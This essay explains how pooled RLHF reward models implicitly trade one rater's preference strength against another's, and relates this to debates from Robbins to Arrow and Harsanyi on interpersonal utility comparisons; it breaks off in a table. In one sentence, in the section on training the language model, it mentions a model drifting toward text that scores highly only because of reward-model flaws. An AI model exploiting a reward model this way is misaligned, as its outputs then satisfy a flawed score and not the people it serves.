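# Interpersonal comparisons of preference strength in pooled reward models

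## What is pooled and what is compared

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. People called raters read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to give any response a single score, and the developers then adjust the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually put all the raters' comparisons into one dataset, with no record of who made which, and fit one reward model to it, called a pooled reward model. Raters often disagree, and a single score per response cannot agree with all of them, so fitting the model settles, intentionally or not, how much one person's preference counts against another's. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether anyone can make such interpersonal comparisons, and on what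 grounds.

Suppose a user writes that her father has just been diagnosed with cancer and asks what to expect. Response A opens with survival rates, while Response B first asks how much she wants to know. Rater 1 finds A slightly more efficient and picks it, though he would have been content with either. Rater 2 nursed a parent through the same illness, finds A close to cruel, and picks B. The dataset has one row with A chosen and B rejected and another with the reverse, but neither row records how much the choice mattered to the rater.

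### From comparisons to a score

Raters could often report how strongly they prefer a response, and sometimes do. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most common interface offers a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point version has a tie in the middle. An early interface at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had eight points and so no option for a tie. But the developers there, like those on other projects, reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model, so one rater's "much better" and another's "slightly better" became the same label.

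Most developers buy comparisons from data vendors, who run professional workforces and agree with the buyer on long written instructions. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Some applications also collect choices from their own users. Developers increasingly have language models do the labelling, or construct pairs automatically where a program can check which answer is right. Nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and machine labels in the latest models. The problem of weighing one person's preferences against another's arises most directly with human labels.

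To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The chance that a rater chooses A over B is then

sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the rater has a 50 per cent chance of choosing each response. A score gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance that the rater chooses the higher-scoring response, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. This is why Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its level. But the formula does fix the size of a unit, because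 a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The size of a gap therefore measures how predictable the rater's choice is.

Training consists in finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison, in the standard formulation that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))),

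and the training procedure adjusts the reward model to make the sum of these losses as small as it can. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen response is ahead by 1, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 1.31 if the chosen response is behind by 1. Economists will recognise the procedure as a binary logit, a standard way of estimating what lies behind a choice between two options.

In the simplest case, many raters compare one pair and the two scores can take any value. This loss is then smallest when the predicted chance that a rater prefers A equals the share of labels favouring A. If 73 out of 100 labels favour A, its score is about 1 higher than B's. If the labels split evenly, as they would if rater 1 and rater 2 supplied the only data, the best-fitting reward model scores A and B the same. Real reward models have less freedom in setting scores. Most responses appear in very few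 comparisons, and the model has to extend what it learns to prompts and responses that no rater has seen.

Each rater's own behaviour can take the same mathematical form. Let u_i(A) be rater i's utility for response A, a number for how good rater i finds it. Rater i then picks A over B with probability

sigmoid(c_i × (u_i(A) − u_i(B))).

The factor c_i is the rater's choice consistency, meaning how reliably the rater's choices follow a given difference in utility. With a utility difference of 1, a rater whose c_i is 1 picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, and a rater whose c_i is 3 does so 95 per cent of the time. As c_i approaches zero, this rate falls towards 50 per cent. The pooled reward model is fitted to the average of these probabilities across raters, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability.

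On this account, preference strength, meaning how much better a person finds one option than another, shows in how often that person would make the same choice, though not in any single label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak but quantifiable preference, provided there is a real preference underneath. *ResponseRank* (2025) goes further and argues that common RLHF methods often capture strength implicitly for this reason, but grants that in many practical cases the data contain only one outcome per comparison. It is harder to determine how much information about strength remains once many people's labels are mixed. Researchers have worked on this question since 2023 and found, among other things, that under ideal conditions the reward model's scores rank responses by their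 Borda score, the share of comparisons they win.

### From the score to the language model

The reward model is only a means. In the next step developers have the language model write responses to a stock of prompts, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards responses that score well. They do not let it chase the score without limit, since it would then drift into odd text that scores highly only because of flaws in the reward model. The usual objective is therefore the average score minus a penalty, λ times the distance between the new model's response probabilities and those of the model that training started from. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.)

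This objective has an exact solution in theory. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is its score. For example, if 55 out of 100 labels favour A over B, that corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, the trained model produces A 55 per cent of the time when λ is 1, matching the labels, but 98 per cent of the time when λ is 0.05. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the language model's behaviour.

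Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, with a score implicit in the language model's own probabilities, and Rawat points out that it therefore has the same aggregation problem.

### What the utilities stand for

As is usual, neither of the two raters is a user like the woman whose father is ill. A small group of evaluators supplies the labels, and the model serves a much larger population of users who may not resemble them. Rawat argues that if the evaluators are contractors who do not represent that population, the trained model optimises whatever rule the pooling happens to implement, and we should not call the result society's preferences.

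A rater's choice may also have nothing to do with the rater's own welfare. Rater 1 is no better off if chatbots quote survival rates early. He may be following his instructions and judging which answer is of higher quality. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) asked in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values, and left the question open. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many tasks, especially those with a clear difference in quality, draw on stable and shared judgements. They are much less confident about tasks that depend on values. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, in which case the raters are answering different questions. Some raters may have no preference and choose an answer only because the interface requires one.

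It seems best to read u_i simply as whatever scale governs rater i's choices. It may measure the rater's welfare or the rater's opinion of quality. The difference affects whether pooling is defensible, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Levels and differences

If the utilities u_i are ordinal, they represent only the order of each rater's preferences, not their strength. If rater 2 prefers B to A, for example, utilities of 1 for A and 2 for B describe her preference as well as 1 and 500 do. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defines two utility functions as ordinally consistent if they rank every pair of options the same way.

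Unlike a ranking, cardinal utility lets us compare the sizes of differences within one person's preferences. We can say, for example, that rater 2's step from A to B is four times as large as her step from B to some third response. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, which use different numbers but order two days' temperature rises the same way. Cardinal utility alone does not justify the claim that rater 1 barely cares and rater 2 cares a great deal, because that claim compares one person's difference with another's.

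One might compare levels across people, to see who is worse off under a given response, or differences, to see whether one person gains more from a change than another loses. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, and they depend on different conventions. In the table, rater 2's utilities are fixed at 5 for A and 9 for B, while rater 1's appear in three versions.

| Rater 1's utility for A and B | Utility of the worse-off rater under A and B | Sum of utilities under A and B |
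|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3 and 2: A is better | 8 and 11: B is better |
| 13 and 12 (zero moved by 10) | 5 and 9: B is better | 18 and 21: B is better |
| 30 and 20 (unit ten times smaller) | 5 and 9: B is better | 35 and 29: A is better |

In the first row rater 1 is worse off whichever response the chatbot gives, so a concern for the worse-off person favours A. Rater 2 gains 4 from B while rater 1 loses only 1, so a concern for total gains favours B. Moving the zero of rater 1's scale reverses the first verdict but cannot change the second, while changing the scale's unit reverses the second. Yet all three rows describe the same man, who prefers A in each and has the same choice frequencies, provided that his choice consistency c_1 in the last row is a tenth of its earlier value.

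Comparing differences in utility across raters requires a common unit but no common zero, an assumption economists call unit comparability. Comparing levels of utility requires both. Pairwise choices depend only on differences, since any constant added to a rater's utilities cancels out of the formula for the choice probability. A developer who wanted to favour the worse-off rater therefore could not tell from the labels which rater that was.

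A pooled score still has to trade one rater's differences in utility against the other's. Suppose it is a weighted sum, w_1 × u_1 + w_2 × u_2, and the utilities in the first row are in a common unit. Response A then scores above B only if w_1 is more than four times w_2. The tie produced by the two labels corresponds to a ratio of exactly four, so that one unit of rater 1's utility offsets four of rater 2's. Actual pooled scores need not be sums with fixed weights, and the rate may vary between pairs of responses. But any single score that ranks or ties A and B trades one rater's gain against the other's loss at some rate.

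Developers never write down the rate at which a pooled reward model trades one person's preferences against another's. Lambert and colleagues list among RLHF's unstated presumptions the idea that one model can represent many people by "aggregating and comparing individual utilities". According to Rawat, the rule for combining preferences results from the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function together, each of which developers choose for ordinary engineering reasons. Economists would first ask whether any fact could make such a rate right or wrong, and Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that one could.

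## Robbins's denial and Arrow's theorem, 1932 to 1951

Robbins, who held the chair of economics at the London School of Economics, was attacking the view, held by most English economists of his day, that their science justified taxing the rich to help the poor. Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge professor who did most to establish welfare economics as a separate subject, gave the argument for it in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He wrote that moving income from a relatively rich man to a relatively poor man "of similar temperament" must raise the total of satisfaction, because it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones.

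In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins set out the argument for transferring income from rich to poor in three steps. First, the more one has of anything, the less one values a further unit of it. Second, the more income one has, the less one values a further pound. Third, a further pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so a transfer from rich to poor that leaves production unharmed raises total utility. Robbins objected that the third step does not follow from the second, because a law about how one person values successive pounds does not show how much a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

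Suppose that person i's utility from income is u_i = a_i × log(income), where a_i is that person's capacity for satisfaction. An extra pound then adds about a_i divided by income to that person's utility, so it adds less as income rises, whatever a_i is. If a rich man with £1,000 a year and a poor man with £100 have equal capacities, the extra pound adds ten times as much to the poor man's utility, and a small transfer to him raises total utility. If the rich man's capacity is ten times the poor man's, the pound adds the same to both. If it is twenty times, the transfer lowers the total. We cannot tell which case is the real one by observing how each man spends his own money.

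William Stanley Jevons had made the same point in 1871. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that if the ratio were the same in all directions, we would never discover the difference. He concluded that every mind is inscrutable to every other. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens its history of the question with this passage.

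Other economists had filled the gap with an assumption. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, finds that Jeremy Bentham's claim that a richer man's extra happiness is smaller than his extra wealth implies that people have similar capacities for satisfaction. Alfred Marshall thought it reasonable to treat a shilling's worth of gratification as equal between two Englishmen only if they belonged to the same class. Francis Edgeworth accepted the law of diminishing marginal utility, but he could not conclude from it that incomes should be equal because he believed that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others.

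### What Robbins denied

Robbins accepted some comparisons between people. We can say that A prefers n to m while B prefers m to n, and the theory of prices needs nothing more. Someone who buys a loaf for sixpence compares the bread with whatever else sixpence would buy. To explain the price, economists never have to compare the buyer's satisfaction from the loaf with the baker's satisfaction from the sixpence.

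Robbins illustrated the difference with two disputes. If you and I disagree about whether A prefers n to m, we can ask A, or offer him the choice and watch what he does. If we disagree about whether A, with £1,000 a year, gets more satisfaction than B, with £2,000, asking them does not help, because each may claim to have more. We could test their blood, but that "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins granted that we make such comparisons every day, but thought they must rest on convention, because people in different times and places make them so differently. If a man from another civilisation told us that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, we might find his view hateful, but we could not refute it.

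Readers have taken three claims from this discussion: that interpersonal comparisons are untestable, that they are value judgements, and that they are meaningless. It matters which of these Robbins held. If the comparisons are untestable, they may still be true, and we can act on our best guess. If they are value judgements, they call for moral argument. If they are meaningless, we cannot even assume that two people have equal capacities, because that assumption would be meaningless too.

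Robbins clearly held that nobody can test interpersonal comparisons. One might object that we often judge from other people's cries and circumstances how much they are suffering, and seem to get it right. His remark about blood suggests he would answer that a cry is evidence of how one person's pain compares with another's only if similar cries go with similar pains in different people, which is the point in dispute. The objection still has some force, because Robbins accepted A's words and behaviour as evidence of what A prefers, and one may ask why they are not also evidence of how strongly A prefers it.

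Robbins also held that the comparisons are value judgements, but his argument for this is weaker. He wrote that comparing the importance of A's preference with B's involves "an element of conventional valuation" and is therefore "essentially normative". But a convention need not be a value judgement (the length of the metre is not one), and a guess about something we cannot check, such as how many hairs Caesar had when he died, is not one either. Robbins may have seen this difficulty. In 1932 he wrote that in our hearts we do not believe men to be equally capable of satisfaction, which is a belief about a fact. In the second edition, of 1935, he changed this to say that we do not regard different men's satisfactions from similar means as equally valuable, which is a value judgement but a different claim. He toned down other passages too. He had written that the part of public finance that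 deals with "social utility" "goes by the board", and he changed this to "must assume a different significance".

Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, points out that Robbins distinguished interpersonal comparisons from judgements about what ought to be done. Adding up people's satisfactions requires comparing them, but Robbins insisted that one could never conclude from the total alone, without a further judgement, that a government ought to maximise it.

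The claim that interpersonal comparisons are meaningless comes from Vilfredo Pareto, the Italian economist who rebuilt the theory of choice on orders of preference. Drakopoulos quotes him as saying that a sum of different people's satisfactions has no meaning, though Pareto assumed the problem solved when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 2002 that Robbins had persuaded the whole profession that such comparisons are meaningless. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* calls this a myth, and the *Essay* supports that. Robbins wrote there that the argument for transfers makes assumptions which, "whether they are true or false", observation and introspection can never verify. He allowed that the assumptions might be true, so he did not consider them meaningless.

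### Equal capacity as an ethical postulate

Robbins explained his position in 1938 in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment in the *Economic Journal* on a paper by the Oxford economist Roy Harrod. He said that the practical differences between them were very slender. As Mises Wire quotes the comment, Robbins described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and found most political calculations that did not treat people as if they were equal "morally revolting". He asked only that economists who say a transfer has raised social welfare state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. Harrod thought this assumption was part of economic science, while Robbins thought that it came from outside and that its justification was more ethical than scientific.

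This was less of a retreat than it may seem, because Robbins had already allowed in 1932 that one could defend equal treatment on grounds of general convenience or by appeal to ultimate values. He added in a footnote that he was "perfectly willing" to accept the assumption as convenient, but that being told it was a scientific fact filled him with "unutterable fury" (changed to "indignation" in the second edition).

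The American economist Murray Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), objected that the concession makes little sense, because without a unit of satisfaction it is unclear what an equal capacity for it could mean. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks comparisons meaningless, but Robbins could have answered that the postulate itself supplies the unit. In the example of the two incomes, we set a_i to the same value for everyone, and the extra pound becomes worth ten times as much to the poor man. "Equal capacity" is then our decision about how to count the two men rather than something we might discover about them. Someone who counts by caste has made a different decision, and we would have to argue with him on moral grounds, as Robbins thought we must.

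Robbins never mentions Pigou, whom historians usually take to be his target, where he criticises the argument for transfers. He names Edgeworth and his own former teacher Edwin Cannan as authorities for that argument, and in a footnote he criticises the American economist Irving Fisher for claiming to measure marginal utility statistically. Later in the chapter he turns to Ralph Hawtrey and J. A. Hobson, who wanted economics to include ethics. The text therefore gives reason to reopen the question of whom Robbins was attacking, as Backhouse (2009) did in *Robbins and Welfare Economics*. Robbins seems to have objected more to the habit of presenting a moral assumption as a scientific result than to any one school.

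According to Scarantino, most journal reactions to the *Essay* were negative, and many critics understood Robbins well enough but doubted that economists could or should keep values out of their science. Robbins accepted comparisons of people's satisfactions as long as the person making them admitted to an ethical assumption. Younger economists close to him went further and looked for a way to judge policies without comparing satisfactions at all.

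### The compensation test

Pareto had given economists one criterion that needs no comparison between people: a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off by their own judgment and nobody worse off. Almost no real policy meets this criterion. In 1846, when Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, consumers gained cheaper bread but landlords lost rent. Someone who refuses to compare the two groups cannot say that repeal was a good idea.

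Nicholas Kaldor, a former student of Robbins, proposed a way around this in 1939. His test was whether those who gain from a change could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. If they could, the change has increased the total available to share, and an economist can recommend it on that ground. Kaldor treated whether the gainers should actually compensate the losers as a political question. John Hicks, another member of Robbins's circle at the London School of Economics, took up the idea the same year in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, and the approach became known as the new welfare economics.

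Suppose that a manufacturer with £1,000 a year would pay up to £30 to have the tariff repealed, and that a smallholder with £100 a year, who lives by selling grain, would need £20 to accept repeal. If the manufacturer paid him £25, each would be £5 better off than under the tariff. Repeal passes the test, and we can establish this by asking each man only what he himself would pay or accept.

But the manufacturer need not pay the compensation. If he doesn't, he is £30 better off and the smallholder is £20 worse off. With the logarithmic utilities from before and equal capacities, the manufacturer gains 0.03 and the smallholder loses 0.22, so total utility falls even though repeal passed the test. Someone who still calls repeal an improvement is treating a pound as worth the same to both men, which is an interpersonal comparison that few people would defend if they had to state it. If the manufacturer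 does pay, nobody loses, and Pareto's criterion would approve repeal with compensation without Kaldor's test.

Hicks answered that if a country follows the test over many decisions, the gains and losses will fall on different people each time, and nearly everyone will come out ahead. This might be true if losses fall more or less at random, but not if the same smallholders keep losing. To find out whether they do, economists have to look at who gains and who loses, which the test was meant to let them avoid.

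In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky also found a logical problem with the test. Suppose a baker and a shepherd live under one of two policies. Under the first, the baker has two loaves and the shepherd has one cheese. Under the second, the baker has one loaf and the shepherd has two cheeses. Each would rather have a loaf and a cheese than two of the same thing.

Moving from the first policy to the second hurts the baker and helps the shepherd, but he could compensate her by giving her one of his two cheeses. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to her original two loaves, and he would still have one cheese, as he did at the start. If he kept a sliver of the cheese he gave her, both would be better off, so the move passes the test. Moving back helps the baker, who returns to two loaves, and hurts the shepherd. She could give him one of her loaves, leaving him with a loaf and a cheese,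 which he prefers to two cheeses, while she would have one loaf, as she did under the second policy. If she kept a crust of the loaf she gave him, both would again be better off, so the move back also passes, and each policy counts as an improvement on the other.

The contradiction arises even though both people have ordinary preferences. One loaf and two cheeses is more cheese but less bread than two loaves and one cheese, so how well either stock can serve the two people depends on how much each needs to be as well off as before. That differs between the two starting points. Scitovsky proposed that a change should pass only if the gainers could compensate the losers and the move back would fail the same test. This removes the contradiction but gives no verdict in the example. William Gorman showed in 1955 that a series of changes, each of which passes even this double test, can end where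 it began.

### Arrow's theorem

Kaldor and Hicks had looked for a single criterion that needed no comparisons between people. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked what any method without such comparisons could achieve. He took the strictest of the three positions, writing that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". He also worked only with the order of each person's preferences. Hicks and R. G. D. Allen had argued in 1934, following Pareto, that observed conduct lets us construct a person's scale of preferences but not identify a particular utility function behind it.

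Arrow wanted a rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces one ranking for society. Society's ranking must be complete, meaning that it orders or ties any two options. It must also be transitive, so if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. In his 1951 book, Arrow adds five conditions.

- There are at least three options that people may rank in any order whatever, and the rule has to cope with all of these rankings.
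- If some people move an option up in their rankings and nobody moves it down, it does not fall in society's ranking.
- How society ranks any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- For no two options is society's verdict the same whatever people prefer.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose every strict preference becomes society's, whatever everyone else prefers.

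Arrow proved that no rule for a finite number of people satisfies all of these conditions. In the second edition, in 1963, he replaced the second and fourth conditions with a single requirement that society prefers x to y whenever everybody does. He also extended the first condition to rankings of all the options, after Julian Blau found a gap in the original proof.

Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose one voter ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and a third z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Every option therefore loses to another by majority vote, and society has no ranking.

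The proof builds the same circle out of groups. A group is decisive if society adopts any preference that all its members share, however everyone else votes. The whole population is decisive, since society follows a unanimous preference. Suppose a decisive group of two or more people is split into two parts. The first part ranks x above y above z, the second ranks y above z above x, and everyone outside the group ranks z above x above y. Both parts put y above z, so society does too. If society also puts x above z, it adopts a preference that only the first part holds and everyone else opposes. If it does not, then transitivity puts y above x, which only the second part prefers and everyone else opposes. Because of independence, the result would be the same whatever people thought of the third option, and a further short argument extends it to every other pair. One of the two parts is therefore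 decisive. Repeating the division eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

### How preference strength drops out

Suppose three villagers must choose a use for an empty plot, and we know their utilities in a common unit, which Arrow did not allow. Two of them drive and mildly prefer a car park to a clinic. The third prefers the clinic. In one version, she is healthy and her preference is as mild as theirs. In the other, she is seriously ill and has no other clinic within reach.

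| | Car park | Clinic | Playground | Empty plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two drivers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Third villager, healthy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third villager, ill | 2 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

When the third villager is healthy, the car park has a total utility of 8 and the clinic 7. When she is ill, the car park still has 8 but the clinic has 104. Her ranking of the four options is the same in both cases, and so is each driver's. A rule that takes only rankings must therefore return the same answer in both cases, so if it chooses the car park when she is healthy, it also chooses the car park when she is ill.

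Rankings of many options can still hint at the strength of a preference. Someone who puts the clinic first and the car park last probably cares more about the difference between them than someone who puts them first and second. The Borda count, a voting method from eighteenth-century France, uses this by giving an option one point for every option ranked below it. With the rankings in the table, the car park gets 8 points and the clinic 7. Suppose the third villager comes to dislike traffic and moves the car park to the bottom of her list, below the playground and the empty plot. The car park drops to 6 points and the clinic wins with 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

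Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules this out. Each villager ranks the clinic and the car park in the same order as before, so society must too. The restriction to rankings excludes utilities, and independence excludes what we could have guessed about them from the rest of the ranking. Society's ranking of any two options can therefore depend only on who prefers which.

Arrow defended this demanding condition with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after people have filled in their ballots. He thought that crossing out the dead candidate's name should not change the order of the survivors. The example is appealing, but it concerns only the removal of an option, whereas the condition also rules out any effect from a voter changing her mind about other options that are all still available. A better reason for the condition is that people could exploit a rule that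 violates it. The drivers could help the car park by moving the clinic to the bottom of their ballots, below an empty plot that they do not want. Another reason, similar to Robbins's, is that a position in a ranking is poor evidence of the strength of a preference. The third villager may have put the playground between the clinic and the car park only because someone happened to propose a playground. Eric Maskin has more recently defended a weaker condition, which allows a rule to take into account how many options a voter ranks between two others.

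None of this proves that groups cannot make reasonable decisions. Every actual method violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting violates transitivity, the Borda count violates independence, and adding utilities uses more information than rankings. Adding utilities works for the villagers only because the table puts all three of them on one scale. Amartya Sen later proved that measuring each person's strength of preference without a common scale would not have been enough. Robbins's postulate of equal capacity would supply that scale, but Arrow's rules cannot use it because they take only rankings.

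### Extended sympathy

Arrow later became interested in allowing some interpersonal comparisons. In the 1963 edition he discussed judgements of the form "it is better to be me in state x than you in state y". He called these extended sympathy and thought them basic to many ordinary judgements about welfare. He returned to them in a 1977 paper. One person makes the judgement by imagining life in each position with the tastes and circumstances of whoever occupies it. For example, most of us would rather be a driver in a village with a clinic and nowhere to park than a sick woman in a village with a car park and no clinic.

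Such judgements are ordinary. Levy and Peart observe that the economist Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about a science of comparison, but that the people in Wicksteed's economic theory easily compare their own needs with other people's. Giving a gift does not require a scientific claim about the recipient's mind. In 1881 Edgeworth put concern for others into a formula, in which each party to a bargain maximises his own utility plus the other's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy".

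Extended sympathy still needs only an order. The judge ranks positions, each made up of a state and a person, without having to say how much better one is than another. We can then find the worst-off person in each state and prefer the state where the worst-off person does best. This does not settle Robbins's doubt, because the man who believes in caste can imagine both lives too and may rank them differently from us. Nobody gets to choose whether to be the driver or the patient, so no actual choice would show which of us is right.

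Arrow also felt, though he admitted he could not state the worry well, that ranking everyone's positions on a single scale denied something about their individuality. If one person can make such a ranking, people seem to differ only in qualities that someone else could imagine having.

Even a judge whom everyone trusted would compare only levels of welfare, so they could not tell us whether the patient would gain more from the clinic than the two drivers would lose. In the 1950s John Harsanyi argued that we could compare such gains and losses by asking what a person would choose if they did not know whose position they would end up in.

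## Harsanyi's case for adding utilities and Sen's account of what each rule needs, 1953 to 1977

Harsanyi, a Hungarian economist, first needed a way to measure one person's gains and losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had devised one in the 1940s. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and one in Paris to staying at home. We give Rome the value 1 and home the value 0, then offer her a choice between Paris for certain and a gamble that sends her to Rome with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent when p is 0.7, the value of Paris is 0.7.

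Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers like these describe all of a person's choices between gambles if the choices meet three conditions. The woman must rank all gambles in one transitive order. If she prefers one gamble to another, she must still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third gamble. Some gamble between Rome and home must be better than Paris and another must be worse, a condition that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls continuity. Someone who meets these conditions always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

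The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with any cardinal utility, but on any such scale the step from home to Paris is larger than the step from Paris to Rome. Harsanyi explained in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, that such a statement has a direct meaning for behaviour. Here it means that she prefers Paris for certain to an even chance of Rome or home.

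### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi argued in 1953 that a judgement about what is good for society must not depend on the judge's own place in it. A rich man who opposes a tax because he would have to pay it is acting out of self-interest, but he would be making a moral judgement if he opposed it without knowing whether he would be rich or poor. The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945. Harsanyi's version has four steps.

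1. An impartial observer compares social states as if she had an equal chance of turning out to be any of the n people in them. She would take on that person's tastes as well as their income and health.
2. She is rational about risk, so she prefers the state with the higher expected utility. Write U(x, i) for how good she finds being person i in state x. She then ranks states by (1/n) × (U(x, 1) + … + U(x, n)).
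3. If she knew that she would be person i, she would rank gambles exactly as person i does, because she would have that person's tastes. Her numbers for being person i can therefore differ from person i's own utilities only in their unit and zero, so U(x, i) = a_i × u_i(x) + b_i.
4. The terms b_i are the same in every state and cancel out. She therefore ranks states by the sum of a_i × u_i(x).

When the three villagers choose between a car park and a clinic, the observer has a two in three chance of being a driver, who loses 1 if the village builds the clinic, and a one in three chance of being the sick woman, who gains 98. On average, the clinic is worth 32 more to the observer than the car park, so the observer chooses it, although two of the three villagers would vote against it.

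These figures are in a common unit only because the observer has chosen the multipliers a_i. She can choose them by ranking gambles over positions. Suppose she has an even chance of being a driver or the sick woman. If she would rather the village had the clinic than the car park, she has judged that the woman's gain is larger than the driver's loss. Arrow's extended sympathy does not allow this comparison.

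John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. He thought that people who did not know their place in society should refuse to assign probabilities to the places they might occupy. They would then choose the society whose worst-off members do best, a rule called maximin. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody who followed this rule could ever cross a street, since a car might hit them. This is a strong objection to maximin as a general rule for living with risk, but Rawls recommended it only for a single choice about people's whole lives. Harsanyi's equal probabilities also need a defence. They express the moral idea that everyone matters equally, so the observer's choice cannot be independent evidence for that idea.

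People may also think differently about justice and risk. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) reports a questionnaire in which respondents ranked either the possible money payoffs of a risky situation or the distribution of income among several people. The answers to the two questions differed systematically, and the differences held across cultures. Harsanyi could reply that he was describing how we ought to judge, and that people who answer the two questions differently have failed to be impartial. On that reading, we cannot learn people's moral views from how they handle their own risks.

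### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument does not use the observer. By the 1950s most economists had given up the idea that social welfare is a sum of people's utilities. Abram Bergson had recommended instead that each person choose a social welfare function, of any mathematical form, to fit their own value judgements. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi proved that three premises leave much less freedom in choosing this function than Bergson had allowed.

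- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the conditions of expected utility.
- Society's preferences between gambles satisfy them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does society. If in addition someone finds it better, society prefers it. This is a Pareto condition applied to gambles as well as to certain outcomes.

It follows that society ranks gambles by the expected value of

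W(x) = w_1 × u_1(x) + … + w_n × u_n(x),

where each weight w_i is positive.

We can see why with two people. If each person gets the same expected utility from one gamble as from another, both are indifferent between the gambles, and by the Pareto condition society is too. Society's value for a gamble therefore depends only on the two people's expected utilities. F(4, 0) is that value when person 1's expected utility is 4 and person 2's is 0.

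Suppose a coin toss decides between two gambles, one worth 4 to person 1 and 0 to person 2, the other worth 0 to person 1 and 2 to person 2. Before the toss, person 1's expected utility is 2 and person 2's is 1. Society also follows expected utility, so F(2, 1) must be the average of F(4, 0) and F(0, 2). The same reasoning applies to any utilities and any odds, and only a weighted sum plus a constant always satisfies it. Multiplying the utilities fails, because F(2, 1) would be 2 while F(4, 0) and F(0, 2) would both be 0. The weights are positive because society welcomes any change that helps one person and harms nobody.

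The mathematics is not in dispute, but critics have attacked the premises about society. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise, that society's preferences must follow expected utility. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, and society is indifferent about which of them recovers. The premise implies that society must also be indifferent between tossing a coin for the dose and giving it to patient 1. Most people would say that the toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can count the unfairness of giving the dose without a toss as part of the outcome, so that the same patient recovering after a toss is a different and better outcome. This saves the premise, but it lets the outcomes include whatever the critic cares about.

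The Pareto condition is open to a similar objection. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject it. Suppose one coin toss decides whether both patients live or both die, and another decides which of them lives while the other dies. Each patient has an even chance of living either way and is indifferent between the tosses, so the Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent too. But someone who values equality has a reason to prefer the first toss, because it guarantees that the patients end up equal.

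Greaves also reports an objection from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think society should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. For example, two men may both want a duel because each is sure he will win. Harsanyi's theorem avoids such cases only by assuming everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### What the weights leave open

The three premises do not determine how much each person counts. Suppose a society of two people must choose between options A and B, and gives each person's utility a weight of 1.

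| | A | B |
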